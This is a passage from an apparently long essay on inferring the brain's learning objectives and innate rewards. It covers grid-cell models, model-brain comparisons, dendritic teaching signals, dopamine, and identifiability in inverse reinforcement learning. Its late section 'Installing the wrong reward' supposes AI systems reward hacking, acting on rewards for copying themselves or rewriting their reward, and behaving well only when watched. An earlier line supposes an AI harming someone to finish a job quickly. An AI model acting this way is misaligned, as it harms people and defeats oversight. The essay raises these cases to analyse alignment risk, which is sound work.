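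In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on this task in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though the study counted a single such unit as a success and concentrated its search on settings known to produce grids. Networks trained to output position as coordinates or as simple bumps of activity developed none. Grids appeared when each output unit was designed to respond around one location and be suppressed in a ring around it. The results also depended heavily on the exact formula for this output code. Some of the earlier papers described one version, but their code contained another that produced grids far more readily.

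The successful networks also lacked an important feature of real grid cells, which come in separate groups, called modules, whose lattice spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Almost all the trained networks developed only one spacing, and the width the programmer had chosen for the output code determined it. Schaeffer, Khona and other colleagues later concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

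These results show that path integration isn't enough to produce grids, so grids are poor evidence that it is an objective of the entorhinal cortex, though it may still be one. Dorrell and colleagues offer a more modest explanation of one feature, the separation into modules. Under their assumptions about efficient coding, two lattices need separate sets of neurons unless the frequency of one is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. A ratio of 1.4 is not close to a whole number. Their account depends on explicit costs and constraints that experimenters can examine one at a time.

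### Trying the methods on systems with a known answer

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested these methods where the right answer was known. They replaced the brain recordings with the activity of artificial networks and checked whether the usual comparisons would identify the right architecture. Success varied widely and depended substantially on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as which images they used.

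*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a language model to search for programs that predict neural activity in a simulated zebrafish, where the wiring from the eye to the motor circuits was known. The search found programs that predicted held-out data with excellent accuracy but failed on new kinds of stimuli, because they relied on statistical shortcuts. It recovered the mechanism much better when it was given information about the wiring. Ranking models by held-out accuracy alone could therefore favor models that have the wrong mechanism.

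Neither study hid an objective and tried to recover it. Braun and colleagues came closer in their simulations, because they knew what function each network computed. They used regression to predict one network's hidden activity from that of another network, which computed either the same function or a different one. Scores were only slightly higher on average when the functions matched. They depended much more on whether each network was a minimum-weight type or a looser one that also carried irrelevant information.

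Part of the reason is that the usual form of regression, ridge regression, penalizes large weights. If a pattern in a network's activity across the pictures has strength λ and the penalty has strength α, the fit keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the part of the neuron's response that follows that pattern. With α = 1, it keeps 90% for a pattern of strength 9 and only 10% for one of strength 1/9. Two networks can therefore contain exactly the same information but score very differently because the patterns that carry it are weaker in one of them.

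*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) derives a model's prediction error from the strengths of its activity patterns, how well those patterns line up with the brain data, and the number of pictures used for fitting. It finds that trained networks beat untrained ones mainly because their patterns line up better with the brain data. *Representation Biases* describes how networks tend to represent some features, often simpler ones, more strongly than others that they also use. A comparison dominated by the strong features could still miss the ones that distinguish two objectives.

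### What the defenders reply

Defenders of the method have answered some of these points. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose judging models by the variation between brains. We shouldn't expect a model to predict one monkey's neurons better than another monkey's neurons do. Researchers would measure the distances from the model to each animal and from each animal to every other. The model would pass if a statistical test couldn't tell the two sets of distances apart and the model's were not systematically larger. Feather and colleagues want to apply the same standard to behaviour.

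By this measure, models already do well in some areas, reaching about 90% of the consistency between animals on common benchmarks for monkey IT and nearly 90% in mouse visual cortex. They fall short in hearing, language and judgements about how objects will move, and far short in part of the monkey frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that some standard vision datasets leave models little room to improve and that the field needs harder ones. This lack of room is a good alternative explanation for the flat Brain-Scores.

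They also reject the charge that researchers are simply gaming the scores. If researchers were, the scores should have climbed steadily, but they have plateaued or even fallen. The big improvements came from real advances in AI, including contrastive objectives, and different comparison methods usually favour the same models. These are reasonable replies, but they do less to show that the scores can identify the brain's objective, because scores on a test that can't distinguish between objectives would also plateau.

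The central argument is the contravariance principle, which Feather and colleagues take from Cao and Yamins. According to this principle, there are fewer ways to do a more demanding task, so sufficiently rich experiments should make the right model easier to find. This is plausible, but the results on linear networks suggest a limit, because a network with spare capacity can solve its task perfectly, and generalize well, with nearly arbitrary hidden activity. Harder tasks will help most if brains, like network A, are under some pressure to be economical. Braun and colleagues give a reason to expect such pressure, but nobody knows how strong it is in the cortex.

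### Have the remedies separated any objectives?

The most direct remedy is to choose stimuli for which the candidate objectives lead to different predictions. The animal-like objects did this for two sets of training categories, and the simulated zebrafish showed that new kinds of stimuli can reveal a bad model when ordinary stimuli would not. Neither result distinguished between broad candidates for the cortex's objective, such as naming objects and telling images apart.

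Widening the range of models has worked better, since adding contrastive networks did distinguish two objectives in the mouse. But it also introduces new competing objectives, such as next-input prediction in the same species. In primates, adding models has mostly produced more objectives that fit equally well. The roadmap suggests searching systematically through combinations of objectives rather than relying on models built for engineering, which would be worth trying despite the expense.

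Causal interventions should, in principle, help more. Researchers have used networks to design images that drive chosen neurons especially strongly, and the neurons responded much as predicted. This is a much stronger test than fitting old recordings, but it tests the network and regression together, and a network trained on a rival objective but showing nearly the same activity would produce nearly the same images. To distinguish the objectives, an intervention would have to change what the animal learns, and the candidate objectives would have to predict different changes.

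Comparing models with the variation between animals is useful mainly for showing when a dataset can no longer distinguish between objectives. If several models already reach 90% of the level that another animal reaches, there is little room left to rank their objectives. The statistical test also needs more animals than many experiments have. With two monkeys, as in the 2014 study of IT, there are two comparisons between monkeys and two between the model and a monkey. Even if the model did worse in both, a rank test on those four numbers would give a *p*-value of at least 1/6, so it could not reject any model at the usual 5% level.

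## Observing the signals that change cortical synapses

Researchers can also study a brain while it learns, rather than comparing its responses after learning with those of a trained network. Learning rules differ in what information must reach each synapse. If experimenters detect some of that information arriving and can stop the learning by blocking it, they have good reason to doubt the rules that don't use it. So far, this work has narrowed down the brain's possible learning rules more than its possible objectives.

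### What each kind of learning requires

Suppose two neurons, Up and Down, control a cursor whose position is Up's firing rate minus Down's. If Up fires at 4 and Down at 3, the cursor is at 1. If the target is at 3, the error is 2, and to correct it Up should fire more and Down should fire less.

In supervised learning, something supplies the target, and each neuron receives the error multiplied by an estimate of its influence on the result. The neuron Up receives +2 and the neuron Down receives −2. The signal differs between neurons, and to compute it the brain needs some estimate of what each neuron does.

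In the simplest kind of reward-driven learning, every neuron receives the same signal, which reflects how much better or worse the outcome was than usual. If the reward is minus the squared error, the usual reward in this example is −4. On one trial Up happens to fire one extra spike, the cursor moves to 2, and the reward rises to −1. Both neurons receive a signal of +3, but only Up departed from its normal activity, so only the synapses onto Up change, and Up fires more in future. On another trial Down fires the extra spike, the reward falls to −9, and a signal of −5 weakens the synapses that drove Down. Over many trials Up becomes more active and Down less active, just as in supervised learning, even though both neurons always receive the same signal.

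If the cortex learns by self-supervision, synapses should change even when an animal merely looks at things. Whether the teaching signal differs between neurons depends on the learning rule. If a network learns a contrastive objective by backpropagation, the standard method of passing an error back through the layers, every unit gets its own signal. A purely Hebbian rule needs no teaching signal.

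### Recognizing a learning rule from recordings

Both rules in the cursor example change each neuron in the same direction, so recordings of the neurons' activity might not distinguish between the rules. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, looked for conditions under which they would. In a brain-machine interface, a computer turns recorded brain activity into movements of a cursor, so the experimenter decides how much each neuron influences the cursor and can change this abruptly. A supervised learner would then still be relying on an outdated estimate of that influence. If it underestimated Down's influence fivefold, the signals would be +2 and −0.4, and most of the change would occur in Up. Reward-driven learning uses no such estimate, so its average changes would still be equal and opposite.

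Portes and colleagues tested this idea in simulation. They trained a network to move a cursor to one of four targets, changed the units' influence on the cursor, and retrained identical copies with each rule. They then measured how learning had changed the way activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, and checked which rule better predicted the change. This method identified the right rule as long as the supervised learner's estimate was wrong enough. It failed once that learner had corrected its estimate, and also for reward-driven networks that received strong feedback about the cursor. It was unreliable for supervised networks when the random fluctuations in their activity followed only a few patterns. The simulations also left out the possibility that a real brain uses several kinds of learning at once in different places.

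A more general method would work without knowledge of the task or the wiring. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, trained 1,056 artificial networks on photographs or speech, some with labels and some with a contrastive objective. Two of their four learning rules were versions of backpropagation. The other two send errors back through separate connections, because a real neuron probably has no access to the strengths of synapses further along. During training they recorded statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its activity, and trained a classifier to identify the learning rule from these records. Given the complete records, their best classifier was almost always right, compared with 25% of the time for guessing. It did nearly as well on architectures left out of its training.

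Nayebi and colleagues then added noise and hid most of the units. Statistics of activity were more robust to this than statistics of connection strengths, and activity is also much easier to record in an animal. They suggest that several hundred neurons, recorded at widely spaced points during learning, may be enough.

The classifier learned from networks whose learning rules the researchers already knew, but as Portes and colleagues point out, experimenters don't know a brain's learning rule. All four rules also send errors backward through the network, so if a brain learned only from broadcast rewards, the classifier would still have to assign it to one of the four.

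### A retracted ranking of learning rules

Comparing networks with existing brain scans at several stages of training takes fewer resources. Leutenegger (2026) did this in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, a preprint released in May 2026, before peer review. Leutenegger trained a small network on 8,000 photographs with each of four learning rules, starting from five random initializations. Two of the rules were backpropagation and a version of it with random feedback connections. The others were predictive coding, in which each layer learns to predict the activity below it, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the order of two neurons' spikes determines whether their connection strengthens or weakens. Leutenegger then used similarity analysis to compare each network with scans of three people who had viewed 720 pictures of objects.

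The preprint reported that the backpropagation network lost 90% of its match to V1 after one pass through the training images, with the correlation falling from 0.102 to 0.011. The predictive coding network lost 25% and the spike-timing network lost 31%. This looked like evidence that local learning rules preserve a brain-like early stage of vision.

In August Leutenegger withdrew that conclusion. A programming error had left part of the predictive-coding and spike-timing networks in training mode during the tests, which hid the decline. With the error fixed, predictive coding lowered the correlation by 0.040 over the whole of training, more than backpropagation's 0.031. A further note weakens the claim that training harms the match at all. With other reasonable choices of analysis, a network trained by backpropagation scored 0.011 higher at V1 than an untrained one.

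This study shows well how much the answer can depend on the analysis, but even a correct version would not reveal the cortex's learning rule. Such a study can show how a particular implementation of a rule affects a network's match to the brain, but it can't separate the rule from its implementation. Leutenegger's predictive-coding network never updated its third layer and barely changed its first, so its results are weak evidence about predictive coding in general. The scans also came from people whose visual systems had finished most of their learning, so the comparison included no recordings of the signals that change synapses.

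### Opposite signals in neighbouring neurons

Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT looked for such a signal in mice. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) let six mice rotate a striped pattern on a screen with their brain activity. They chose eight or ten neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group rotated the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated them away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. As in the cursor example, the experimenters knew which neurons should become more active and which less active. The mice improved over 14 days, mainly by reducing activity in the neurons that turned the stripes away from the target.

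The researchers looked for the teaching signal in the dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their inputs. Theorists had proposed that feedback arrives on the branches far from the cell body, where it would not interfere with ordinary sensory input. Activity in these branches closely follows activity in the cell body, so the team first estimated the dendritic response to expect from a given response near the cell body, then examined when the actual response was larger or smaller.

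Dendritic responses in the neurons that helped were relatively large while the error was shrinking and small while it was growing, and the neurons that hindered showed the reverse pattern. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. The opposite patterns appeared in all six mice, but the average difference between the groups was small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation.

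To test whether learning needs these signals, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and the mice did not learn the task. Mice without this treatment succeeded on 63% of trials in the early sessions and 80% in the later ones. With the dendrites suppressed, the figures were 51% and 56%, neither reliably above the 50% expected by chance.

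The intervention was not very selective. In separate recordings, it reduced the rate of activity events near the cell body by about four-fifths. The researchers recalibrated the task so that the mice still had a fair chance of reaching the target with this quieter activity, but very quiet neurons may learn poorly for other reasons. Francioni and colleagues also say that some of the dendritic activity may be part of moment-to-moment computation rather than a teaching signal. An experiment by Scheib and colleagues supports this possibility. According to a review published by eLife, they found that dendritic signals in mice performing a licking task were closely tied to the sound that indicated which way to lick.

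The signals don't match textbook backpropagation exactly either, because they followed the change in the error, not its size. Still, the result is the best direct evidence that cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. In a news story from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Harnett contrasts these individual signals with learning from broadcast chemicals such as dopamine, which he calls workable but inefficient.

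### Changes in visual cortex without reward

Neurons in the visual cortex change as animals learn to tell pictures apart for a reward, and many researchers have attributed this to the task. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista et al., 2025) separated the effect of the task from the effect of seeing the pictures. Mice ran through virtual corridors with natural textures on the walls, such as leaves in one and circles in another. Thirsty mice could get water in one corridor after a sound, and within about two weeks they were licking there in anticipation. Other mice ran through the same corridors for similar periods with no water reward. A control group saw only striped walls.

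The researchers recorded from roughly 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time and counted those that responded differently to the two corridors. After training, many such neurons had appeared in the medial visual areas, which lie nearer the brain's midline, while V1 had changed little. The medial increase was similar whether or not the mice received water, and it did not occur in the control mice.

A harder discrimination gave the same result. When the researchers introduced a different, unrewarded patch of the leaf texture, the trained mice at first licked at it as they had at the original. By the time they stopped, their neurons separated the two leaf patterns more clearly. The same separation had developed in the mice that never received water, for which the distinction had no consequences. Only the anterior visual areas differed between the groups. In the trained mice, these areas developed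 a signal that built up in anticipation of water and switched off when it arrived.

Zhong and colleagues inferred that mere exposure should speed up later learning of a task, and their behavioural experiments confirmed it. Their first comparison of the two groups used only four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice, so it could have missed a moderate effect of reward. The unrewarded mice received no water, but if exploring new surroundings is itself rewarding to a mouse, they were not learning without any reward. Still, the evidence is strong that most of the change did not depend on the task.

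This fits self-supervised learning but doesn't show which kind. Contrastive learning, predicting the next image, and a more local rule would all operate during simple exposure. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* uses one such local rule, a mixture of Hebbian and predictive plasticity, to model unsupervised learning in IT.

### Dopamine errors that do not measure reward

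Dopamine is the best-known candidate for a broadcast teaching signal, and neuroscientists usually interpret it as a reward prediction error. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) argues that some dopamine signals instead carry an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Suppose a mouse turns left 90% of the time when it hears a low tone. If it turns left again, the error is 0.1, and if it turns right, the error is 0.9, whether or not a reward follows. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal tends to do in that situation, so it could build habits without any information about whether they lead to reward.

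In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in two parts of the rat striatum, a structure deep in the brain, tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. They used sensory preconditioning, in which an animal first learns that one neutral cue follows another and only later learns that a cue predicts a reward.

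These findings complicate the roadmap's plan to infer rewards from dopamine. If researchers mistook the mouse's action prediction error for a reward prediction error, they would conclude that the mouse liked turning right. They need to know what kind of prediction error a dopamine signal carries before they can use it to infer a reward.

### From the signal to the objective

A teaching signal constrains the objective mainly through its size, its sign and the conditions under which it appears. In the cursor example, an objective of half the squared error gives Up a signal equal to the error, so errors of 1, 2 and 4 produce signals of 1, 2 and 4. An objective of the absolute error would give a signal of 1 each time. Careful measurements of size could distinguish these objectives, but the signs alone could not, because both objectives give Up a positive signal and Down a negative one. The dendritic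 recordings mostly establish the signs. The recorded signals also followed changes in the error, so they don't directly fit either objective.

A neuron-specific signal also doesn't imply a supervised objective. Harnett's mice were working for sugar water, so their neuron-specific signals apparently served a reward. Engineers use backpropagation to train networks on rewards, labels and text prediction. In the simulations by Nayebi and colleagues, the classifier could recognize a learning rule across several objectives. This helps in finding the rule, but it means that the rule alone reveals little about the objective. The classifier did noticeably worse when transferred from networks trained with labels to networks trained contrastively, so the course of learning may carry some trace of the objective. Portes and colleagues also describe simulations by Kepple and colleagues in which networks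 with different objectives took different amounts of time to learn tasks. Timing might therefore distinguish some objectives that produce similar activity.

The reward-free changes in mice narrow down the objective more, because they make it unlikely that the medial visual areas learn mainly from the task reward. Several self-supervised objectives remain possible, and even the one that fits best may be hard to interpret. In the earlier comparison of models of mouse vision, Nayebi and colleagues noted that the use of a contrastive objective isn't obvious, the way it is for an objective such as recognizing predators.

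The clearest evidence about teaching signals comes from a task whose objective the experimenters chose. They could recognize the signal because they knew how each neuron affected the stripes. Nobody knows how each neuron affects natural behaviour. Francioni gives the example of someone learning the piano, where recordings could show which activity changes with practice but not which neurons should change to improve the playing. An experimenter trying to infer the objective of natural learning therefore can't easily tell which signals are errors or what they are errors about.

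## Inferring rewards from behaviour

Harnett's mice turned the stripes for sugar water, a reward the researchers chose. No experimenter sets the rewards for most of what animals and people do, so researchers have to infer those rewards from the choices animals and people make. Inverse reinforcement learning is a formal way to do this. It looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward under a given reward function.

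People infer rewards from behaviour informally whenever they guess why someone did something, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cognitive science models that treat mind-reading this way. Engineers came to the problem from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether watching a controller act would reveal the costs it minimizes. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

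Inferring a reward from behaviour is attractive mainly because the reward can carry over to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the method with behaviour cloning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions, such as turning right at a particular intersection. If roadworks close the intersection, the copied action is useless, but a machine that has inferred the expert's destination can find another route.

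### Fitting a reward to choices

The researcher begins by describing the animal's situation: the states it can be in, the actions open to it, where each action is likely to lead, and how steeply the animal discounts the future (γ). Then comes a reward function with adjustable weights, for instance one for being near water and another for being in the dark. The researcher also needs a model of how rewards turn into choices, because real animals don't do the same thing every time. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an animal in state *s* picks action *a* with probability

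$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for the action plus the discounted value of whatever follows, and β sets how strongly the animal favours actions with higher *Q*. An animal with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β nearly always takes the best action. In between, mistakes become rarer as the reward they forfeit grows. The name refers to entropy, a measure of unpredictability, because an agent would choose this way if it earned a bonus, on top of its rewards, for keeping its choices unpredictable.

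An algorithm then alternates between predicting how an animal with the current weights would behave and adjusting the weights to bring that behaviour closer to the recordings. Suppose a mouse chooses between two spouts and picks A 73% of the time, with B's reward fixed at 0 and β at 1. If A's reward also starts at 0, the model predicts that the mouse picks A half the time, which is 23 percentage points too low. Raising A's reward by twice the gap brings it to 0.46 and the predicted share to 61%. The next round brings the reward to 0.69 and the share to 67%, and the reward eventually settles at about 1.

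For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, each round takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem every time it changes the weights.

### What a 73% preference can mean

The answer of 1 depended on fixing β at 1. When a choice has no further consequences, the formula reduces to

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where Δ is A's reward minus B's. The choices depend only on the product βΔ, and a share of 73% means that the product is 1. A mouse with a reward difference of 1 and a sharpness of 1 fits. So does a mouse that barely prefers A, with a difference of 0.1, but chooses ten times as sharply. And so does a mouse that prefers B, with a difference of −1, and tends to pick whatever it likes less, with a sharpness of −1. Recording more trials would only measure the 73% more precisely.

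The scale of a recovered reward does not matter on its own, but it does once a designer combines that reward with another one. Suppose an AI that maximizes total reward earns 0.5 for finishing a job quickly, and can only do so by hurting someone. It will hurt them if the penalty is 0.1, but not if it is 1.

A mouse that picks what it likes less seems implausible, and researchers normally rule it out by assuming that β is positive. The same possibility is harder to dismiss for a smoker who says he wants to quit but smokes on 73% of the occasions when he could. He may find smoking rewarding and be choosing sensibly, or he may prefer not to smoke and be bad at acting on that preference.

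### Zero rewards and shaped rewards

Even an animal that always chooses perfectly leaves its rewards ambiguous. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found a condition that picks out every reward function consistent with a given way of behaving. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, a list *R* of rewards for each state fits the behaviour π if, for every alternative action *a*,

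$$P_\pi V \ge P_a V, \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

*V* is the value of each state if the animal keeps behaving as observed. The left side is the expected value of the next state after the animal's usual action, and the right side is the expected value after action *a*. So the rewards are consistent with the behaviour if no alternative action leads to a higher expected value. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero, and the condition holds for any behaviour.

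Nobody thinks animals want nothing, so researchers prefer rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. That still leaves a more troublesome family of rewards, which Ng and two colleagues had described in 1999. In potential-based shaping, one takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* to

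$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best behaviour unchanged in any environment. For example, a mouse at the entrance of a corridor with water at the far end can stay there or walk to the middle, and from the middle it can go on to the water or turn back. Reaching the water gives a reward of 10, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If Φ is 5 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, the reward becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for walking to the middle, −5 for turning back and 10 − 5 = 5 for reaching the water. From the entrance, going all the way to the water has a discounted return of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as 0.9 × 10 under the original rewards. Walking to the middle and back has a return of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, also as before.

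One of these mice cares only about water. The other enjoys reaching the middle of the corridor, hates turning back and likes water half as much, but the same behaviour is best for both. If Φ is the value function, the shaped reward equals the reward prediction error, δ, from the ice-cream example.

For maximum-entropy agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity goes. Pick any value function *v* at all, and the reward

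$$f(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right]$$

produces exactly the observed behaviour π. If *v* is zero everywhere, the result is an animal that lives entirely for the moment and likes each action more the more often it takes it. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves 100 rewards free.

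### Separating goals from irrationality

All of this assumes that the researcher knows how the animal turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, if only by ignoring the reward. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Whatever an AI then does on the person's behalf, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible.

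Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal their rewards. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. One very short pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Each is little more than a record of the behaviour. A sensible pair cannot be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward has to reproduce the same behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also gives a pair that is about equally simple and produces the same behaviour.

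A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts reward functions with scientific theories. Two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. A reward function and its mirror image also predict the same behaviour from the person, but an AI that maximized one would work against the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue qualitatively that a sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones, and they call this a conjecture. Their reason is that a sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine, and a complete account of the planner would need to include the size of each shift. The argument is persuasive, but people often agree about each other's motives, so they must share assumptions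 about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set.

Their result also applies less strongly to innate rewards than to human values in general. Without some such assumption, there may be no answer to what the smoker "really" wants. But whether nicotine drives his reward circuits is a question about his brain, which researchers can investigate with evidence other than his behaviour.

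### Changing the environment

If the planner is known, further experiments can remove much of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh give the example of a mouse that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may want only *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square *y* on the way. Moving the walls can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the mouse then starts 11 steps from *x* and 4 steps from *y*, goes to *y* and stays there. If its discount factor is 0.8 per step, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as *x*. If the factor is 0.9, the minimum is 48%, so the experimenter still needs to know the mouse's discount factor.

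They also describe an ideal experimenter who can connect states however she likes. She first lets the animal choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then she lets it choose between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, varying the odds until it is indifferent. If a mouse is indifferent between a dark corner and a 30% chance of the best state, the corner is worth 0.3 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1). Since she can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

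An experimenter who can only move walls does worse, but still far better than with one maze. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even their best estimate of the rewards was off by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes that an algorithm chose to be informative, the largest error fell to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random.

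Cao and colleagues proved that observing a maximum-entropy agent in two settings is typically enough to determine its reward up to an added constant, if the settings differ in where actions lead or in how steeply the agent discounts. Suppose a mouse presses a lever and receives water worth 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing is worth 9 to this mouse, and a second mouse that valued pressing itself at 9 would press equally often. If the water is delayed by one more step, pressing is worth 8.1 to the first mouse but still 9 to the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives related conditions for two and three agents.

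These proofs rely on conditions that a laboratory usually can't guarantee. The reward must stay the same across settings, but a mouse that drinks enough water in one maze will find water less rewarding in the next. The researcher also has to know β and γ. If the settings are too similar, small errors in measuring the behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the earlier theorems also assume each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, while people's impatience is often inconsistent over time. Adding more environments may not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, however many are used, because a strange enough planner can fit the behaviour in all of them.

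### Mice with changing rewards

Researchers have applied these methods mainly to mice, and several recent models let the reward change over time. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) used recordings of thirsty mice choosing between a left and a right spout. Only one spout gave water, and the water switched sides during the task. The model assumes that a mouse moves between several "intentions", each with its own reward function. The researchers fitted versions with different numbers of intentions, and the version with three yielded three different strategies.

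The mouse's state in this model is its memory of recent trials. With two spouts and two outcomes, each remembered trial multiplies the number of states by four, so remembering five trials gives 1,024 states, and the recordings soon contain too few examples of each. The three intentions are also hard to interpret as separate goals, because the experimenters knew that the mice wanted water throughout. They may instead be three ways of looking for water, which is useful to know but reflects what the mice had learned rather than what they wanted.

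*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents a method that lets the weights of the reward function vary continuously. The researchers tested it on simulated tasks with known rewards, then on mice in a maze and mice moving freely. Recovering the reward requires the value of every state, which the method can calculate only when the states are discrete, so the researchers checked the recovered rewards only in discrete experiments. The check is therefore missing for freely moving animals, whose innate rewards most need explaining.

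Rewards inferred from behaviour can also be checked against dopamine. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed mice that explored an arena with no explicit reward. Software had divided depth-camera recordings of the mice into short units of behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing. The researchers inferred a range of possible rewards from the behaviour alone and compared it with dopamine measured in the same experiment. The average inferred reward correlated at about 0.3 with the average dopamine fluctuation.

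This is encouraging, because the behavioural model did not use the dopamine data. But a correlation of 0.3 means the two share only about 9% of their variance. Since some dopamine signals are action prediction errors, even a strong match would not prove that the model had identified what the mice like.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) is in the same line of work as the dynamic inverse reinforcement learning of Ashwood, Jha and Pillow. *MA-UITD* (2026) addresses social behaviour among several agents. Social rewards are harder to infer because an animal's actions depend on what it expects the others to do.

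### Installing the wrong reward

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions that the data allow give the same result in the intended application. For example, a researcher who wants to predict what a mouse will do in the same maze tomorrow can use any reward function that fits, including one that rewards the mouse for being in the middle of corridors.

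An AI designer needs much more, because the AI will probably discount the future differently from the animal, and then shaping is no longer neutral. An AI that discounts at 0.8 and receives the shaped corridor rewards gets 4.5 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.5 for walking in and turning back. If the water ran out, it would pace in and out of the corridor indefinitely, a form of reward hacking that the designer introduced by copying the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found a similar effect in a toy problem with two experts whose discount factors were not given to the algorithm. For every pair of discount factors, there was a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalized badly to new tasks. In the paper's other designed problems, only the true discount factors fit the behaviour at all, so the danger varies a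 lot with the data.

The AI will also have options that the animal never had. Skalse and colleagues note that changing the reward for an impossible transition by any amount doesn't change the expected reward of any action. A mouse can't copy itself or rewrite its own reward circuits, so we can't infer from its behaviour how rewarding those would be. A capable AI could act on whatever rewards the fitting procedure happens to assign to them.

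The most basic difficulty is that the designer copies the reward but not the planner. In the mouse with a reward difference of −1 and a sharpness of −1, two errors cancel and the mouse mostly picks A. An AI that received this reward and chose well would pick B almost every time. For a less extreme case, suppose the data come from people who give money to beggars, and the fitted reward is for the approval of onlookers, when the real cause was distress at someone else's suffering. Both explain the donations if most of them happened on busy streets. An AI with the approval reward would be generous only when someone was watching, and it would have a reason to make sure that someone was.

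## Inferring rewards from dopamine recordings

We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a mouse likes water or dislikes it and chooses badly. A brain recording might let us, if it picks up a signal that depends on the reward and not on how well the mouse acts on it. Dopamine neurons are the obvious place to look for such a signal. Many of them have their cell bodies in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, and release dopamine in the striatum. The roadmap proposes inferring the reward from their firing, which might avoid much of the machinery of inverse reinforcement learning.

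### From firing rates to rewards

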